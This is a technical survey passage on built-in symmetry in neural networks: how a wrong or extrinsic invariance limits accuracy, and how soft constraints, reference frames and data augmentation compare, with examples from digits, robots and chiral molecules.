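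A real handwritten 9, however, is seldom an exact half-turn of anybody's 6. Its stem may be straighter, for example. If no 9 is an exact rotation of a 6, the total dissent is zero, and a rotation-invariant network can in principle separate the two digits.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested this with a network that is invariant under quarter-turns and reflections. For printed digits, their theory gives a ceiling of 90% accuracy. The network reached 92.5%, and they attribute the excess to fonts in which a rotated 9 differs slightly from a 6. It still recognised only 63% of the 6s and 76% of the 9s, compared with 95% and 96% for an ordinary convolutional network. The gap was smaller on handwritten digits, where it recognised 93.7% of the 6s and 95.3% of the 9s, against 98.0% and 96.8% for the ordinary network. Its largest loss there was on the 2s, which a designer worried only about 6s and 9s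 would have overlooked. Accuracy on the 2s was 91.8% instead of 98.6%, because a reflected 2 can look like a 5.

Where the orbits match exactly, trained networks come close to the bound. In another of the paper's experiments, a simulated robot had to either stack a triangle on a cube, which works the same way in a mirror, or push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. A mirror-symmetric controller cannot do the pushing task reliably because it cannot distinguish left from right. If a share c of the tasks is stacking, the controller can succeed at most c + (1 − c)/2 of the time, or 75% when the two tasks are equally common. The measured success rates followed this limit closely as c varied, while an ordinary network did about equally well on every mixture.

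Wang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, computed a ceiling for a less obvious case. Their network looked at two pictures of three toy ducks and estimated how far the ducks had turned between them, in steps of 45 degrees. The experimenters then reversed the sign of the correct angle whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one in the first picture. Rotating both pictures together could now change the correct answer, so rotation invariance was incorrect. Reversing the sign makes no difference to 0 or 180 degrees, which are two of the eight possible answers. For the other six, half of each orbit has one sign and half has the other. The best possible accuracy is therefore

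2/8 × 1 + 6/8 × 1/2 = 62.5%.

The invariant network's accuracy matched this figure, and an ordinary network outperformed it.

### Averages in place of answers

When the output is a number and the error is squared, an invariant model's best choice on each orbit is the average of the correct outputs, weighted by how often each input occurs. The remaining error is their variance, so

error ≥ Σ P(orbit) × (variance of f on the orbit).

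If an orbit has two equally likely inputs with correct outputs 2 and 6, the best constant prediction is 4 and its mean squared error is 4. If the first input is three times as likely as the second, the best constant prediction is 3 and its error is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 9 = 3.

For an equivariant model, outputs must be compared after undoing each transformation. If the group's action on outputs preserves distances, the lower bound on the model's mean squared error is the variance of g⁻¹f(gx) over the orbit. Consider a network that predicts how smoke drifts in a place where the wind always carries it east at speed 1. The network's input does not include the wind, and its predictions must rotate with the scene under quarter-turns. Undoing the four turns changes the eastward arrow into arrows pointing east, south, west and north. If all four orientations are equally common, these arrows average to zero,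 so the network's best prediction is no drift, with a squared error of 1. An unconstrained network could learn the wind from a few examples.

### Why validation misses a wrong symmetry

An incorrect symmetry produces errors on held-out data, but an extrinsic symmetry that fails in reality does not. Suppose the data contain upright 6s but no 9s, and every 9 is a 6 rotated by 180 degrees. A rotation-invariant network can learn to recognise the 6s perfectly. Held-out data from the same source also contain no 9s, so the network passes every such test, however large. But it labels every 9 a 6. If 9s make up 10% of the inputs in use, accuracy falls from 100% to 90%, and all the errors are on 9s.

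An ordinary network trained on the same data might also call a 9 a 6, since the data contain no examples labelled "9". But D'Amour and colleagues found that retraining a network with another random seed can change its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, so several retrained copies may disagree about the 9, which would be a sign that the data do not determine the answer. Built-in invariance removes this disagreement, whether or not the symmetry is true, because each copy must treat a 9 exactly as it treats the matching 6. If all the copies classify the 6 correctly with 99% confidence, they also call the 9 a 6 with 99% confidence.

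Rotating the held-out images will not reveal a wrong symmetry if the tester keeps their original labels. An upside-down 6 would still be labeled "6", and the invariant network would again get a perfect score. The tester would be checking whether the model is symmetric while assuming that the task is. Wang had to check that assumption separately for the block-pushing simulator.

Only a new observation can expose the failure, such as asking a person to read the upside-down 6 or running the robot on a tilted table. One clear counterexample refutes the symmetry, but a successful trial supports it only for similar inputs and transformations, so confirming that a mug is still a mug after a half-turn is no evidence that a digit stays the same digit.

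### Extrinsic symmetry during training

An extrinsic symmetry also affects how well a network learns the inputs that do occur. Experiments by Wang, Park and colleagues and by Wang, Zhu and colleagues examined this effect. Both groups tested their networks on the same kind of data they had trained them on, so the results do not show whether the extrapolated outputs were right.

In the duck experiment, if the camera were directly overhead, turning the ducks would be equivalent to turning the picture. With a tilted camera, turning the whole picture produces a view that the camera could never record, so invariance under picture rotations is extrinsic. Wang, Park and colleagues found that the invariant network still learned better than an ordinary one with a similar number of weights, especially from small training sets. This was true for all the image distortions they tried that made the symmetry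 extrinsic. Training the ordinary network on rotated pictures nearly closed the gap.

The advantage also held for simulated robots that learn by trial and error. In five manipulation tasks, such as picking up a block or opening a drawer, a symmetric controller with a tilted camera outperformed all the baselines. Its performance fell as the camera moved from overhead towards the horizontal, particularly between 30 and 15 degrees. The symmetric version of another learning method also learned faster in seven standard control tasks, even though checkered floors and random stars in the background broke the symmetry of the images. But when the experimenters randomly reflected the robot's camera image at every step, which made the assumed symmetry incorrect, the symmetric controller barely learned, while an ordinary network still found a useful strategy.

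Wang, Zhu and colleagues showed a year later that an extrinsic symmetry can make learning harder as well. A small version of their counterexample has four points in space:

| Point | Label |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | + |
| (−1, −1, 1) | + |
| (1, −1, −1) | − |
| (−1, 1, −1) | − |

In a dataset of four points in three dimensions, the third coordinate determines the label, and a horizontal plane separates the two classes. Suppose the classifier must be invariant under reversing the sign of the third coordinate. This symmetry is extrinsic because no reflected point is in the data, but it prevents a linear classifier from using the third coordinate. In the first two coordinates, the + points are at two opposite corners of a square and the − points are at the other two. No straight line separates them, so the classifier gets at most three of the four points right.

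A more flexible invariant classifier could solve this problem, because all four points lie on different orbits, but it would have to learn a more complicated rule. The paper's larger experiment used two interleaved spirals at different heights. An ordinary network only had to find the gap in height. A network that ignored the difference in height had to learn the boundary between the spirals, and its accuracy fell as the share of such data grew. In a robot version, shades of grey distinguished the left side of the workspace from the right, and the mirror image of a scene never occurred in the data. The mirror-symmetric controller succeeded in 71.5% of trials, compared with 99.5% for the ordinary one.

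A wrongly assumed symmetry seems to hurt when it discards information that makes the task easy. Reflecting the spirals removes the one coordinate that separates them, whereas rotating a picture of ducks discards little that the network needs. Wang, Zhu and colleagues leave a general criterion to future work.

### The petal task

Comparing a symmetric network with an ordinary one doesn't show whether the particular symmetry matters or whether any equally strong constraint would have the same effect. Adly (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* with a deliberately misaligned control. The inputs are points in a ring-shaped region of the plane. A point at angle θ is labeled 1 if cos(nθ) > 0 and 0 otherwise. The labels form a pattern like a flower with n petals, and rotating it by 1/n of a full turn leaves every label unchanged. Adly then added 5% random label errors.

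All the networks had 1,185 weights. The symmetric network averaged its output over n rotated copies of the input, spaced 360/n degrees apart. The misaligned network also averaged over n copies, which took the same amount of computation, but spaced them only 0.7 times as far apart. A third network had no constraint, and a fourth had weight decay, a penalty on large weights that Adly set to restrict the network about as much as the averaging did. The table gives the smallest training set with which at least three of five runs reached 80% accuracy. Adly tried sizes from 50 to 6,400, each double the last, and a dash means no size was enough.

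| Petals (n) | Misaligned rotations | No constraint | Weight decay | Correct rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 800 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 4 | 800 | 200 | 200 | 50 |
| 6 | 3,200 | 800 | 800 | 100 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 1,600 | – | 200 |
| 12 | – | 6,400 | – | 400 |

With three to eight petals, the misaligned network needed 4 to 16 times as many examples as the unconstrained one to reach the target, and with twelve petals it never did.

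Some trigonometry shows why. With four petals, the misaligned rotations are 0, 63, 126 and 189 degrees. Averaging the pattern cos(4θ) over these four angles shrinks it to about 18% of its height, because petals in one copy fall on gaps in another. The correct rotations, 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, leave its height unchanged. (The misaligned angles do not form a group, since 189 + 63 = 252 is not among them, so this network is only roughly invariant. Even an approximate wrong symmetry was costly.)

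The statistical evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. Theory for some simpler models predicts that a symmetry with n rotations reduces the data requirement by a factor of n. Adly therefore measured the slope of the logarithm of this factor against the logarithm of n, which should be 1. The estimate for the correct symmetry was 1.28, with a 95% interval from 0.92 to 2.05 that ignores variation between runs. A smaller replication with new random seeds gave 0.47, with an interval from −0.63 to 1.72 that includes this variation. In that replication, the correct symmetry only halved the data requirement for twelve petals, from 3,200 to 1,600. A rerun with more closely spaced training sizes was inconclusive.

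The misaligned network's slope was −0.77, with an interval from −1.93 to 1.48. Because the interval includes zero, the slope does not establish that misalignment is worse than no constraint. Only the gap between the correct and the misaligned symmetry clearly excludes zero (1.97, with an interval from 0.79 to 3.26). But a slope measures whether the disadvantage grows with the number of petals, so a constant disadvantage would give a slope of zero. The direct comparison in the table is better evidence of harm, although it comes from five runs per cell on one synthetic task.

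Adly replaced up to 30% of the training labels with labels from a rule that lacked the symmetry, and the slope for the correct symmetry stayed between 1.12 and 1.28. With 30% of the labels replaced, the misaligned network failed completely at six or more petals. Adly also trained a network on the average of its outputs over correctly rotated copies of each input, but gave it only one copy at test time. In the main experiment, this network never reached the target with three or more petals, because training had constrained only the average and the individual outputs could be wrong. When Adly averaged at test time as well, the network became identical to the symmetric one.

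### Mirror-image molecules

Many neural networks for chemistry have reflection symmetry built in, although experts know it is wrong for some tasks. Some molecules are chiral, which means that no rotation turns them into their mirror image, just as no rotation turns a left hand into a right hand. Chemists call the two forms enantiomers and label them R and S. Only the S form of ibuprofen relieves pain, and one form of thalidomide is toxic. Dumitrescu, Korpela and colleagues (2024), in *Field-based Molecule Generation*, report that about 27% of the molecules in GEOM, a widely used collection of drug-like molecules, contain chiral structures.

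Whether reflection invariance is correct depends on what the network predicts. An isolated molecule has the same energy as its mirror image, so the symmetry suits a network that predicts energies. It is wrong for a network that predicts how well a molecule binds to a protein, because proteins are chiral and a molecule and its mirror image can bind to them differently. A network that receives only the distances between atoms is reflection-invariant even if its designer didn't intend it, because reflection preserves every distance.

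If R and S forms are equally common, each orbit under reflection contains one of each, and the error bound limits a reflection-invariant classifier to 50% accuracy. *Learning 3D Representations of Molecular Chirality with Invariance to Bond Rotations* (2021) tested this on 466,000 three-dimensional structures of 78,000 enantiomers. Two networks without reflection invariance, ChIRo and SphereNet, exceeded 98% accuracy, while the reflection-invariant SchNet and DimeNet++ failed to learn the task.

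Removing the wrong symmetry is necessary for this task but not sufficient. *Chi-Geometry* (2025) also tested a plain message-passing network whose architecture allowed it to distinguish the two forms, but it did no better than chance. Networks that generate new molecules have a related problem when reflection symmetry is built in, because they produce each form as often as its mirror image. *Boltzmann-Expected Molecular Design with Decoupled Annealing Flows* (2026) warns that dropping the constraint may not help, because the network may learn the same symmetry from its training data. Dumitrescu and colleagues represent each molecule as a density on a three-dimensional grid, turn it to a standard orientation and use an ordinary convolutional network. In a simplified test, their generator reproduced the proportions of the two forms in its training data.

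An architecture's name does not reliably indicate its symmetry. The group SE(3) includes rotations and translations in space but not reflections. *Learning Molecular Chirality via Chiral Determinant Kernels* (2026) lists the SE(3)-Transformer among reflection-sensitive networks, but *Chi-Geometry* describes the same model as reflection-invariant and reports that it classified R and S forms at chance.

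Hume, Bamberger and Bronstein (2026), in *Symmetry Slippage in Equivariant ML*, study how networks acquire symmetries that nobody prescribed. In their simplest example, the designer wants invariance under rotations of the plane and gives the network the lengths of two vectors u and v and their inner product. These inputs are also invariant under reflections, but the target changes sign when a reflection moves v to the other side of u. The trained network matched the target on one side of u and had the wrong sign on the other, the same kind of error as confusing 6s with 9s. Adding the determinant of u and v as an input corrects the error, much as in Villar and colleagues' construction for three dimensions.

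Other cases are harder to repair. Hume and colleagues show that for a symmetry group from special relativity, adding the determinant or any other analytic function, such as a polynomial, as a feature does not help. They also prove that computing the full symmetry of an architecture is, in general, at least as hard as deciding whether two graphs are the same up to relabelling, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. Testing for a symmetry the designer wants is easy by comparison. The features they added improved performance in nine research areas where they had found unwanted symmetry.

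Reflection symmetry can help a network classify chirality if reflections also act correctly on the output. A mirror swaps the labels R and S, so the task is equivariant under reflections but not invariant. *Spin-Weighted Spherical Harmonics Enable Complete and Scalable E(3)-Equivariant Networks* (2026) trained networks on R forms alone and tested them on S forms. A network with the correct behaviour under reflection classified 94.1% of the S forms correctly. Another network, which lacked some of the features that change sign in a mirror, got 0%. This second network reached 98.3% when the training data contained both forms, so it was able to learn the distinction. When it was trained only on R forms, nothing in the data penalised always answering R, and testing on held-out R forms could not have revealed the problem.

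### Confidence under a wrong symmetry

Most classifiers report a confidence with each label. A classifier is well calibrated if, for instance, it is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (Berman, Ginesin and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds on the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, for models whose symmetry does not match the data.

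A classifier with an incorrect built-in symmetry can still be well calibrated. On the orbits where 6s and 9s occur in the ratio 12 to 8, an invariant classifier can answer "6" with 60% confidence and be right 60% of the time. A user might still wrongly conclude that the images are ambiguous, when confidence is low only because the network ignores which way up they are. Trained networks may not achieve even this calibration. In an experiment with spirals whose labels partly contradicted the symmetry, Berman and colleagues measured calibration errors of up to 25%. The error fell as the share of data with correct symmetry rose.

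Another experiment tested networks that predict a vector together with a variance, which should describe the random noise in the data. In one task, the correct output was the input vector turned by 90 degrees, with no noise. A network that is equivariant under all rotations in space cannot produce this output. Rotations about the input vector leave it unchanged, so by the stabilizer argument the output must lie along the same line. The network predicted vectors close to zero and very large variances, so its own error appeared as noise in the data. When the correct output did lie along the input vector, the same network was accurate and predicted much less noise.

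Building in a correct symmetry did not reliably improve calibration. A galaxy's class does not depend on its orientation, and networks with larger rotation groups classified galaxy images more accurately, but their calibration error showed no consistent trend. In predictions of a molecule's dipole moment, a measure of how unevenly its charge is spread, the noise estimates of an ordinary network and a symmetric one included nearly the same amount of the networks' own error.

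## Symmetries that hold only partly

The true function may be only nearly symmetric. For example, a real metal plate is slightly thicker in some places than in others, so rotating a hot spot slightly changes how the heat spreads. A function may also be symmetric only under some transformations. A handwritten 6 is still a 6 after a turn of 10 degrees, but not after a turn of 180. In other cases, a symmetric law acts in an asymmetric setting. The laws of motion have no preferred direction, but dominoes always fall downwards. A designer can often recover the full symmetry in such cases.

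### Near and partial symmetry

Wang, Walters and Yu (2022), in *Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics*, call a function ε-approximately equivariant if

‖f(gx) − g f(x)‖ ≤ ε for every g and every x.

An exactly symmetric model cannot match an approximately symmetric function everywhere, but it can still extrapolate. If the model's error at x is e(x), the function departs from the symmetry by at most ε, and the group's action on outputs preserves distances, then the triangle inequality limits the model's error at gx to e(x) + ε. A similar bound holds for an approximately symmetric model of an exactly symmetric function. A small violation of the symmetry therefore adds only a small error on unseen orientations. Wang tested this with the world models for three-dimensional scenes by breaking the rotational symmetry of the simulated world. The equivariant model's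 error on unseen orientations rose, but it stayed below the ordinary network's error even when symmetry-breaking exceeded 50%.

Petrache and Trivedi (2023), in *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance*, consider the set of transformations under which a function violates the symmetry by at most ε. If ε is zero, this set is always a group, but the rotations of up to ten degrees do not form a group. If every image kept its label under a ten-degree turn, eighteen such turns would change a 6 into a 9 and leave its label the same. The invariance must therefore fail for some images, perhaps for a 6 lying on its side. If each turn may change the output by up to ε, eighteen turns may change it by up to 18ε.

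Some networks learn which transformations to treat as symmetries. *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023) describes a method by Romero and Lohit that learns a non-uniform weighting over the group of transformations. But a network trained only on upright digits can't learn from them how far a digit can be rotated before its label changes.

### Gravity as an input

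Throw a ball with velocity v, and let c be the acceleration due to gravity. After a time t, the ball has moved by

D(v, c) = t v + ½ t² c.

Under constant gravitational acceleration c, an object with initial velocity v has displacement D(v, c) = t v + ½ t² c after time t. If a rotation Q acts on the velocity alone, the displacement becomes t Qv + ½ t² c, which differs from Q D(v, c) unless Q leaves c unchanged. If gravity rotates too, D(Qv, Qc) = Q D(v, c) for every rotation, so the law is fully symmetric. The symmetry seems to fail only when c is missing from the inputs.

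In *Learning Physical Dynamics with Subequivariant Graph Neural Networks*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2022) treat gravity as an additional input vector in a network based on inner products. With gravity fixed, the remaining symmetries are rotations about the vertical axis and reflections in vertical planes, which together form the stabilizer of the gravity vector.

The gravity-aware network was tested on simulated scenes in which it had to predict whether two objects would touch. In the domino scenes used for training, the dominoes always fell from left to right. GNS, a network without rotational symmetry, reached 78.6% accuracy on such scenes but 53.3% when they were randomly rotated horizontally. Training GNS on rotated scenes raised its accuracy on them to 74.7%. The gravity-aware network reached 89.1% in every horizontal direction. Without the gravity input, the same design was fully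 rotation-equivariant and reached only 79.6%, so the gravity input accounted for much of the network's advantage.

This symmetry applies to pairs of a scene and a gravity vector. Rotating both together gives the same physical situation in different coordinates. Tilting the table while gravity still points down changes the angle between the table and gravity, which no rotation of the pair can do. In an example from Han and colleagues, dominoes on a slope are correctly predicted to slide, but the symmetry did not guarantee this prediction. It also does not guarantee correct predictions under weaker gravity, as on the Moon, because rotations preserve the length of the gravity vector.

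A network can also learn the preferred direction. *Equivariant Sheaf Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test with five charged particles in a uniform gravitational field. Fully equivariant networks had mean squared errors of about 0.10 to 0.13. The error fell to about 0.02 both when the network received the true direction and when it learned one from the data. However, a learned direction is a constant inside the network, so somebody has to update the direction if the apparatus turns over. If the direction is an input, a sensor can supply it.

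### Reference frames and random inputs

A vector such as gravity leaves some rotational symmetry in place, but a reference frame (three perpendicular axes) leaves none, because every rotation except the identity moves at least two of the axes. Vadgama, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks*, used frames in a network that divides three-dimensional objects into their parts. The training objects all had a standard orientation. The table gives the average overlap between predicted and true parts, in percent.

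| Network | Standard orientation | Random rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation-equivariant | 84.27 | 84.17 |
| Rotation-equivariant, with a reference frame | 85.44 | 85.39 |
| Same design, with coordinates as plain numbers | 85.34 | 36.65 |
| Translation symmetry only | 85.20 | 31.58 |

The frame and the plain coordinates both indicate which way up an object is, and they help about equally on familiar orientations. Only the frame keeps this advantage on rotated objects, because it rotates with them. In predicting human motion, however, adding a frame raised the error from 5.43 to 5.73 in a network without velocity inputs, but lowered it from 4.77 to 4.69 in a network with them.

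Using a frame also requires knowing the object's orientation. Michaeli, Maron and Soudry (2026), in *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation*, used the same architecture to classify objects. It reached 88.0% accuracy with a frame and 83.7% without one. When they rotated the objects but not the frame, the network with a frame fell to 14.8%, while the network without one stayed at 83.6%. A frame therefore moves part of the problem to whatever system estimates the object's orientation.

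Frames also avoid the stabilizer constraint, under which an equivariant network must return an arrow of length zero for a centred square. A square together with a frame has no rotational symmetry, so the network can return any arrow, such as one along the first axis. Michaeli and colleagues use a theorem by Goel and colleagues to show that, if the frame stays fixed, a sufficiently flexible equivariant network can approximate every continuous function of the other input, symmetric or not. All the extrapolation then depends on rotating the frame correctly.

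If the input has no natural frame, the network can draw one at random. For the pencil balanced on its tip, each draw gives one direction of fall, and all directions are equally likely. Vadgama and colleagues treat the known frame and the missing one as two extremes of the same idea. A network with a known frame receives complete information about the pose, while an ordinary invariant network treats every pose as equally likely.

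Kaba and Ravanbakhsh propose a rule that needs no randomness, which they call relaxed equivariance. For every g and x, it requires

h(gx) = g s h(x) for some s in the stabilizer of x.

If x has no symmetry, s is the identity and the rule is ordinary equivariance. For the square, s can be any number of quarter-turns, so the network can output any one of four equivalent arrows. The output at x then narrows the output at gx to four possible arrows.

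An equivariant network can also give its output more symmetry than the stabilizer constraint requires. If an atom has three equally distant neighbours at 120-degree angles, the vectors to them sum to zero, which is unchanged by every rotation. *Reducing Symmetry Increase in Equivariant Neural Networks* (Lin, Cen and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that computes how much extra symmetry a given choice of features makes unavoidable, so that designers can choose better features.

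### Soft constraints

Often nobody knows what breaks a symmetry, or cannot measure it. The designer can then make the symmetry a preference that the data may overrule. Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021), in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, replace each equivariant layer A with a sum A + B, where B is an unrestricted layer. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty, which *Regularizing Towards Soft Equivariance Under Mixed Symmetries* (2023) gives explicitly. With one weight matrix for each path, it is

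‖A‖²/(2σ_a²) + ‖B‖²/(2σ_b²).

This penalty corresponds to a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before training, with variance σ_a² for the symmetric path and σ_b² for the other path. Since B can also represent symmetric maps, the symmetric part of the combined layer has variance σ_a² + σ_b², while the rest has variance σ_b². The prior therefore favours symmetry even if σ_b is larger than σ_a.

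In two physics tasks, Finzi and colleagues found that this network performed about as well as an exactly equivariant one when the symmetry was exact, and about as well as an unconstrained one when the symmetry was wrong. It outperformed both when the symmetry was approximate, as for a double pendulum in wind. They also tested translation symmetry on a standard set of small photographs, where a network biased toward convolution but not restricted to it had an error of 12.6%, compared with 12.0% for a convolutional network and 37.6% for an unconstrained one. The benefit was less reliable in simulated robots. When predicting motion over 100 steps, the soft network had a lower error than an ordinary network for a swimming robot (2.75% against 3.9%) but a higher one for a four-legged robot (20% against 16%).

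An unrestricted layer needs a great many weights. The relaxed group convolution of Wang, Walters and Yu needs fewer. On the ring of 100 sensors, it mixes several filters ψ_l in proportions that vary with position:

W_ij = Σ_l c_l(j) ψ_l(i − j).

If each proportion c_l is the same at every position, the symmetry is exact. With three filters, the layer has 300 filter weights and 300 proportions, compared with 100 weights for an exact convolution and 10,000 for an unrestricted layer. Training starts from equal proportions and penalises differences between them.

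Wang and colleagues tested relaxed networks on simulated smoke whose buoyancy depended on where the smoke entered, which broke the symmetry under quarter-turns. Their best relaxed network, which used a related construction, had a forecasting error of 0.80 at later times in the same simulations, compared with 1.05 for an exactly equivariant network and 1.21 for an ordinary convolutional one. When Michaeli and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026, the relaxed network had an error of 0.794 and the exact one 0.812. Most of the relaxed network's advantage over the exact one disappeared, probably because the exact network was better trained. On measurements of real air jets, the relaxed network did better than the exact one (0.17 against 0.21), but on ocean currents all the networks did about equally well.

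### How much symmetry to impose

Petrache and Trivedi prove a bound that describes the trade-off. Let n be the number of training examples and λ the share of the group's transformations that the model must respect. If the model respects them exactly and nλ is large, the part of the bound that depends on λ has the form

C² λ^(2/d) + C₁/√(nλ),

where d is a measure of the group's dimension, and C and C₁ do not depend on n or λ. The first term grows with λ because more symmetry excludes more functions. The second shrinks because symmetry makes each example more informative. With d = 1, setting the derivative to zero gives a best λ proportional to n^(−1/5), so 32 times as much data halves the best share of symmetry.

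Petrache and Trivedi argue that the existence of an optimum supports matching a model's symmetry to that of the data. The bound supports this less strongly than they suggest, because C depends on how steeply the true function can change but not on how symmetric it is. The formula therefore gives the same λ even when the function is perfectly symmetric and imposing the full symmetry would exclude nothing useful. The result is also only an upper bound, and it covers only test data from the same distribution as the training data.

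### A soft constraint outside the training support

The smoke simulations contained all four orientations, so they too tested the networks only on familiar ones. A small example shows what happens when part of an orbit is missing. Let the model be

f(x) = a|x| + bx,

where a|x| is the part that is invariant under reflection. Fit it to data with y = x, using only positive x. There |x| and x are equal, so the data require a + b = 1 and nothing more. The prediction at −1 is a − b, which could be any number.

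A soft preference for symmetry might minimise a²/9 + b², which penalises b more heavily. Substituting b = 1 − a and setting the derivative to zero gives a/9 = 1 − a, so a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. Other preferences fit the data equally well:

| Preference | a | b | Prediction at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact symmetry (b = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Minimise a²/9 + b² | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Minimise a² + b² | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
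| Minimise a² + b²/9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 |

More positive examples would not change these predictions. If the penalty is a²/r + b², the prediction at −1 is (r − 1)/(r + 1), which depends only on r, the strength of the preference. Finzi and colleagues used σ_a² = 100,000 and σ_b² = 1 in their physics experiments. In this toy model, those values give r = 100,001 and a prediction of 0.99998, which is almost exactly symmetric.

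The soft model has an advantage once the data include a negative input. If the correct output at −1 is −1, the soft model can fit it with a = 0 and b = 1, while the exactly symmetric model cannot. Without such an example, the soft model is not necessarily better, even when the symmetry is only approximate. Suppose the true function is |x| + 0.05x, so the correct output at −1 is 0.95. The exactly symmetric model predicts 1.05, and the soft model with r = 9 predicts 0.84, which is slightly further from the correct output. The soft model would be right only with r = 20, and that value cannot be determined from positive inputs.

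Starting from a symmetric model does not solve the problem. Without a penalty, gradient descent on positive inputs changes a and b by the same amount, so a − b keeps its initial value. A model that starts exactly symmetric, at a = 0.2 and b = 0, ends at a = 0.6 and b = 0.4 and predicts 0.2 at −1. Methods that learn how far to relax the symmetry in each layer, such as the one in *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation* (2026), have the same problem when the training data contain only one side of the reflection.

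Michaeli and colleagues avoid this drawback by relaxing the symmetry only during training. They add a fixed signal to the input, multiplied by a factor that falls to zero by the end of training, so the finished network is as symmetric as the original design. On randomly rotated objects, this raised the accuracy of VN-PointNet from 67.5% to 79.6% but barely changed that of the stronger VN-DGCNN. In the smoke task, it lowered the error from 0.812 to 0.798, and keeping the signal in the finished network lowered it only slightly more, to 0.796. Much of the benefit of relaxing the symmetry in that task therefore seems to come from easier training, and a designer can get that benefit while keeping exact symmetry on unseen orientations.

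## Learning a known symmetry through data augmentation

A designer who knows a task's symmetry can leave the architecture unconstrained and use data augmentation instead, training on transformed copies of the examples with labels transformed to match. Augmentation has long been standard in image recognition, and it is now replacing built-in symmetry in some scientific models. Santos-Escriche and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which had built-in equivariance in version 2 but learns the symmetry from augmented data in version 3.

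In the toy model f(x) = a|x| + bx, fitting positive examples of y = x required only that a + b = 1, so the prediction at −1 depended on how strongly the designer preferred symmetry. Suppose the designer now augments the data with a copy of every example, with the sign of x reversed and the label unchanged. Fitting the copies requires a − b = 1, so a = 1 and b = 0, and the prediction at −1 is 1. The strength of the preference no longer matters because −1 now lies inside the training support.

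Augmenting the training data with every transformation in the group also extends its support to whole orbits. A network that is accurate on the augmented data is accurate on those orbits, whether or not it is symmetric elsewhere. The true function must still have the symmetry, because the designer labels the transformed copies by assuming it. For example, rotating 6s by 180 degrees and keeping their labels would train a network to mistake 9s for 6s.

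### What augmentation optimises

For an invariant task, training with augmentation minimises

R(h) = average of ℓ(h(gx), y) over all examples (x, y) and all transformations g,

where the loss ℓ measures how far a prediction is from the label. Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, point out that this makes the loss symmetric but need not make the network symmetric. The formula rewards h(gx) for being close to y. It puts no constraint on h at inputs outside the augmented data.

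Linear models with a convex loss are an exception. A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average of the individual losses, as with squared error. Let h(x) = w·x, and let each g act on inputs as a matrix. Replacing w by gᵀw changes the prediction at x to w·gx. Since R averages over the whole group, this only reorders its terms, so all the weight vectors gᵀw have the same R. By convexity, R is no larger at their average, w̄. The model with weights w̄ is exactly invariant, because w̄·x is the average of w·gx over the whole orbit. If only one weight vector minimises R, minimising R must therefore give a model that is invariant at every input, however far from the data.

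The data may leave some weights undetermined, though. Add two terms to the toy model:

f(x) = a|x| + bx + c·max(0, x − 2) + d·max(0, −x − 2).

If the examples and their mirrored copies lie between −2 and 2, the new terms are zero on all of them, and training never changes c or d. If these weights started at the random values 0.4 and −0.2, the trained model is exactly symmetric between −2 and 2, but its output is 3.4 at 3 and 2.8 at −3. A deep network can contain many units like these, which respond only to inputs unlike the training data.

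### Early tests on unfamiliar images

Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, tested how far learned invariance extends. They trained small five-layer networks on 10,000 handwritten digits in all four quarter-turn orientations, leaving out the 9s to avoid confusion with 6s. One network had built-in invariance, one was trained with augmentation alone, and one was trained with augmentation and a loss penalty for changing its output when the image was rotated.

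| Network | Accuracy (%) | Invariance error | Similarity of important pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in invariance | 94.6 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation only | 94.0 | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Augmentation and penalty | 87.9 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The invariance error is based on the squared distance between the network's raw outputs, before conversion to probabilities, for an image and its rotated copy. The last column shows how similar the pixels that most affected the decision were in the two images, after they were turned back to the same orientation. Augmentation alone gave almost the same accuracy as built-in invariance, but the low similarity suggests that the network had learned separate features for each orientation.

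Moskalev and colleagues then gradually blended the digits with pictures of clothing. After even a slight change in the images, the augmentation-only network's class probabilities began to depend on orientation, while those of the other two networks remained nearly invariant.

Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022) found a milder effect in an earlier study, *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*. They trained convolutional networks on digits, with augmentation by 45-degree rotations. Both these networks and networks with built-in rotations exceeded 98% accuracy. On other kinds of images, the augmented networks' internal features were somewhat less invariant than those of the networks with built-in rotations, but far more invariant than those of untrained networks. The two studies used different architectures and measures of invariance, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

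Kvinge and colleagues also found that low sensitivity can look like invariance. Rotating an image changed the class probabilities of untrained networks less than those of either type of trained network, because an untrained network gives nearly the same output for any image. An invariance score on unfamiliar data is therefore hard to interpret without checking that the output responds to changes that should matter.

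### Loss terms that reward symmetry

The penalty in the third network of the table is an example of a symmetry loss. For an invariant task, training minimises

prediction loss + ν × average of ½‖h(x) − h(gx)‖²,

where ν sets the strength of the penalty. The second term involves no labels, so a designer could also compute it on unlabelled images from outside the training support. Moskalev and colleagues computed it only on digits, and the invariance still survived the blending with clothing.

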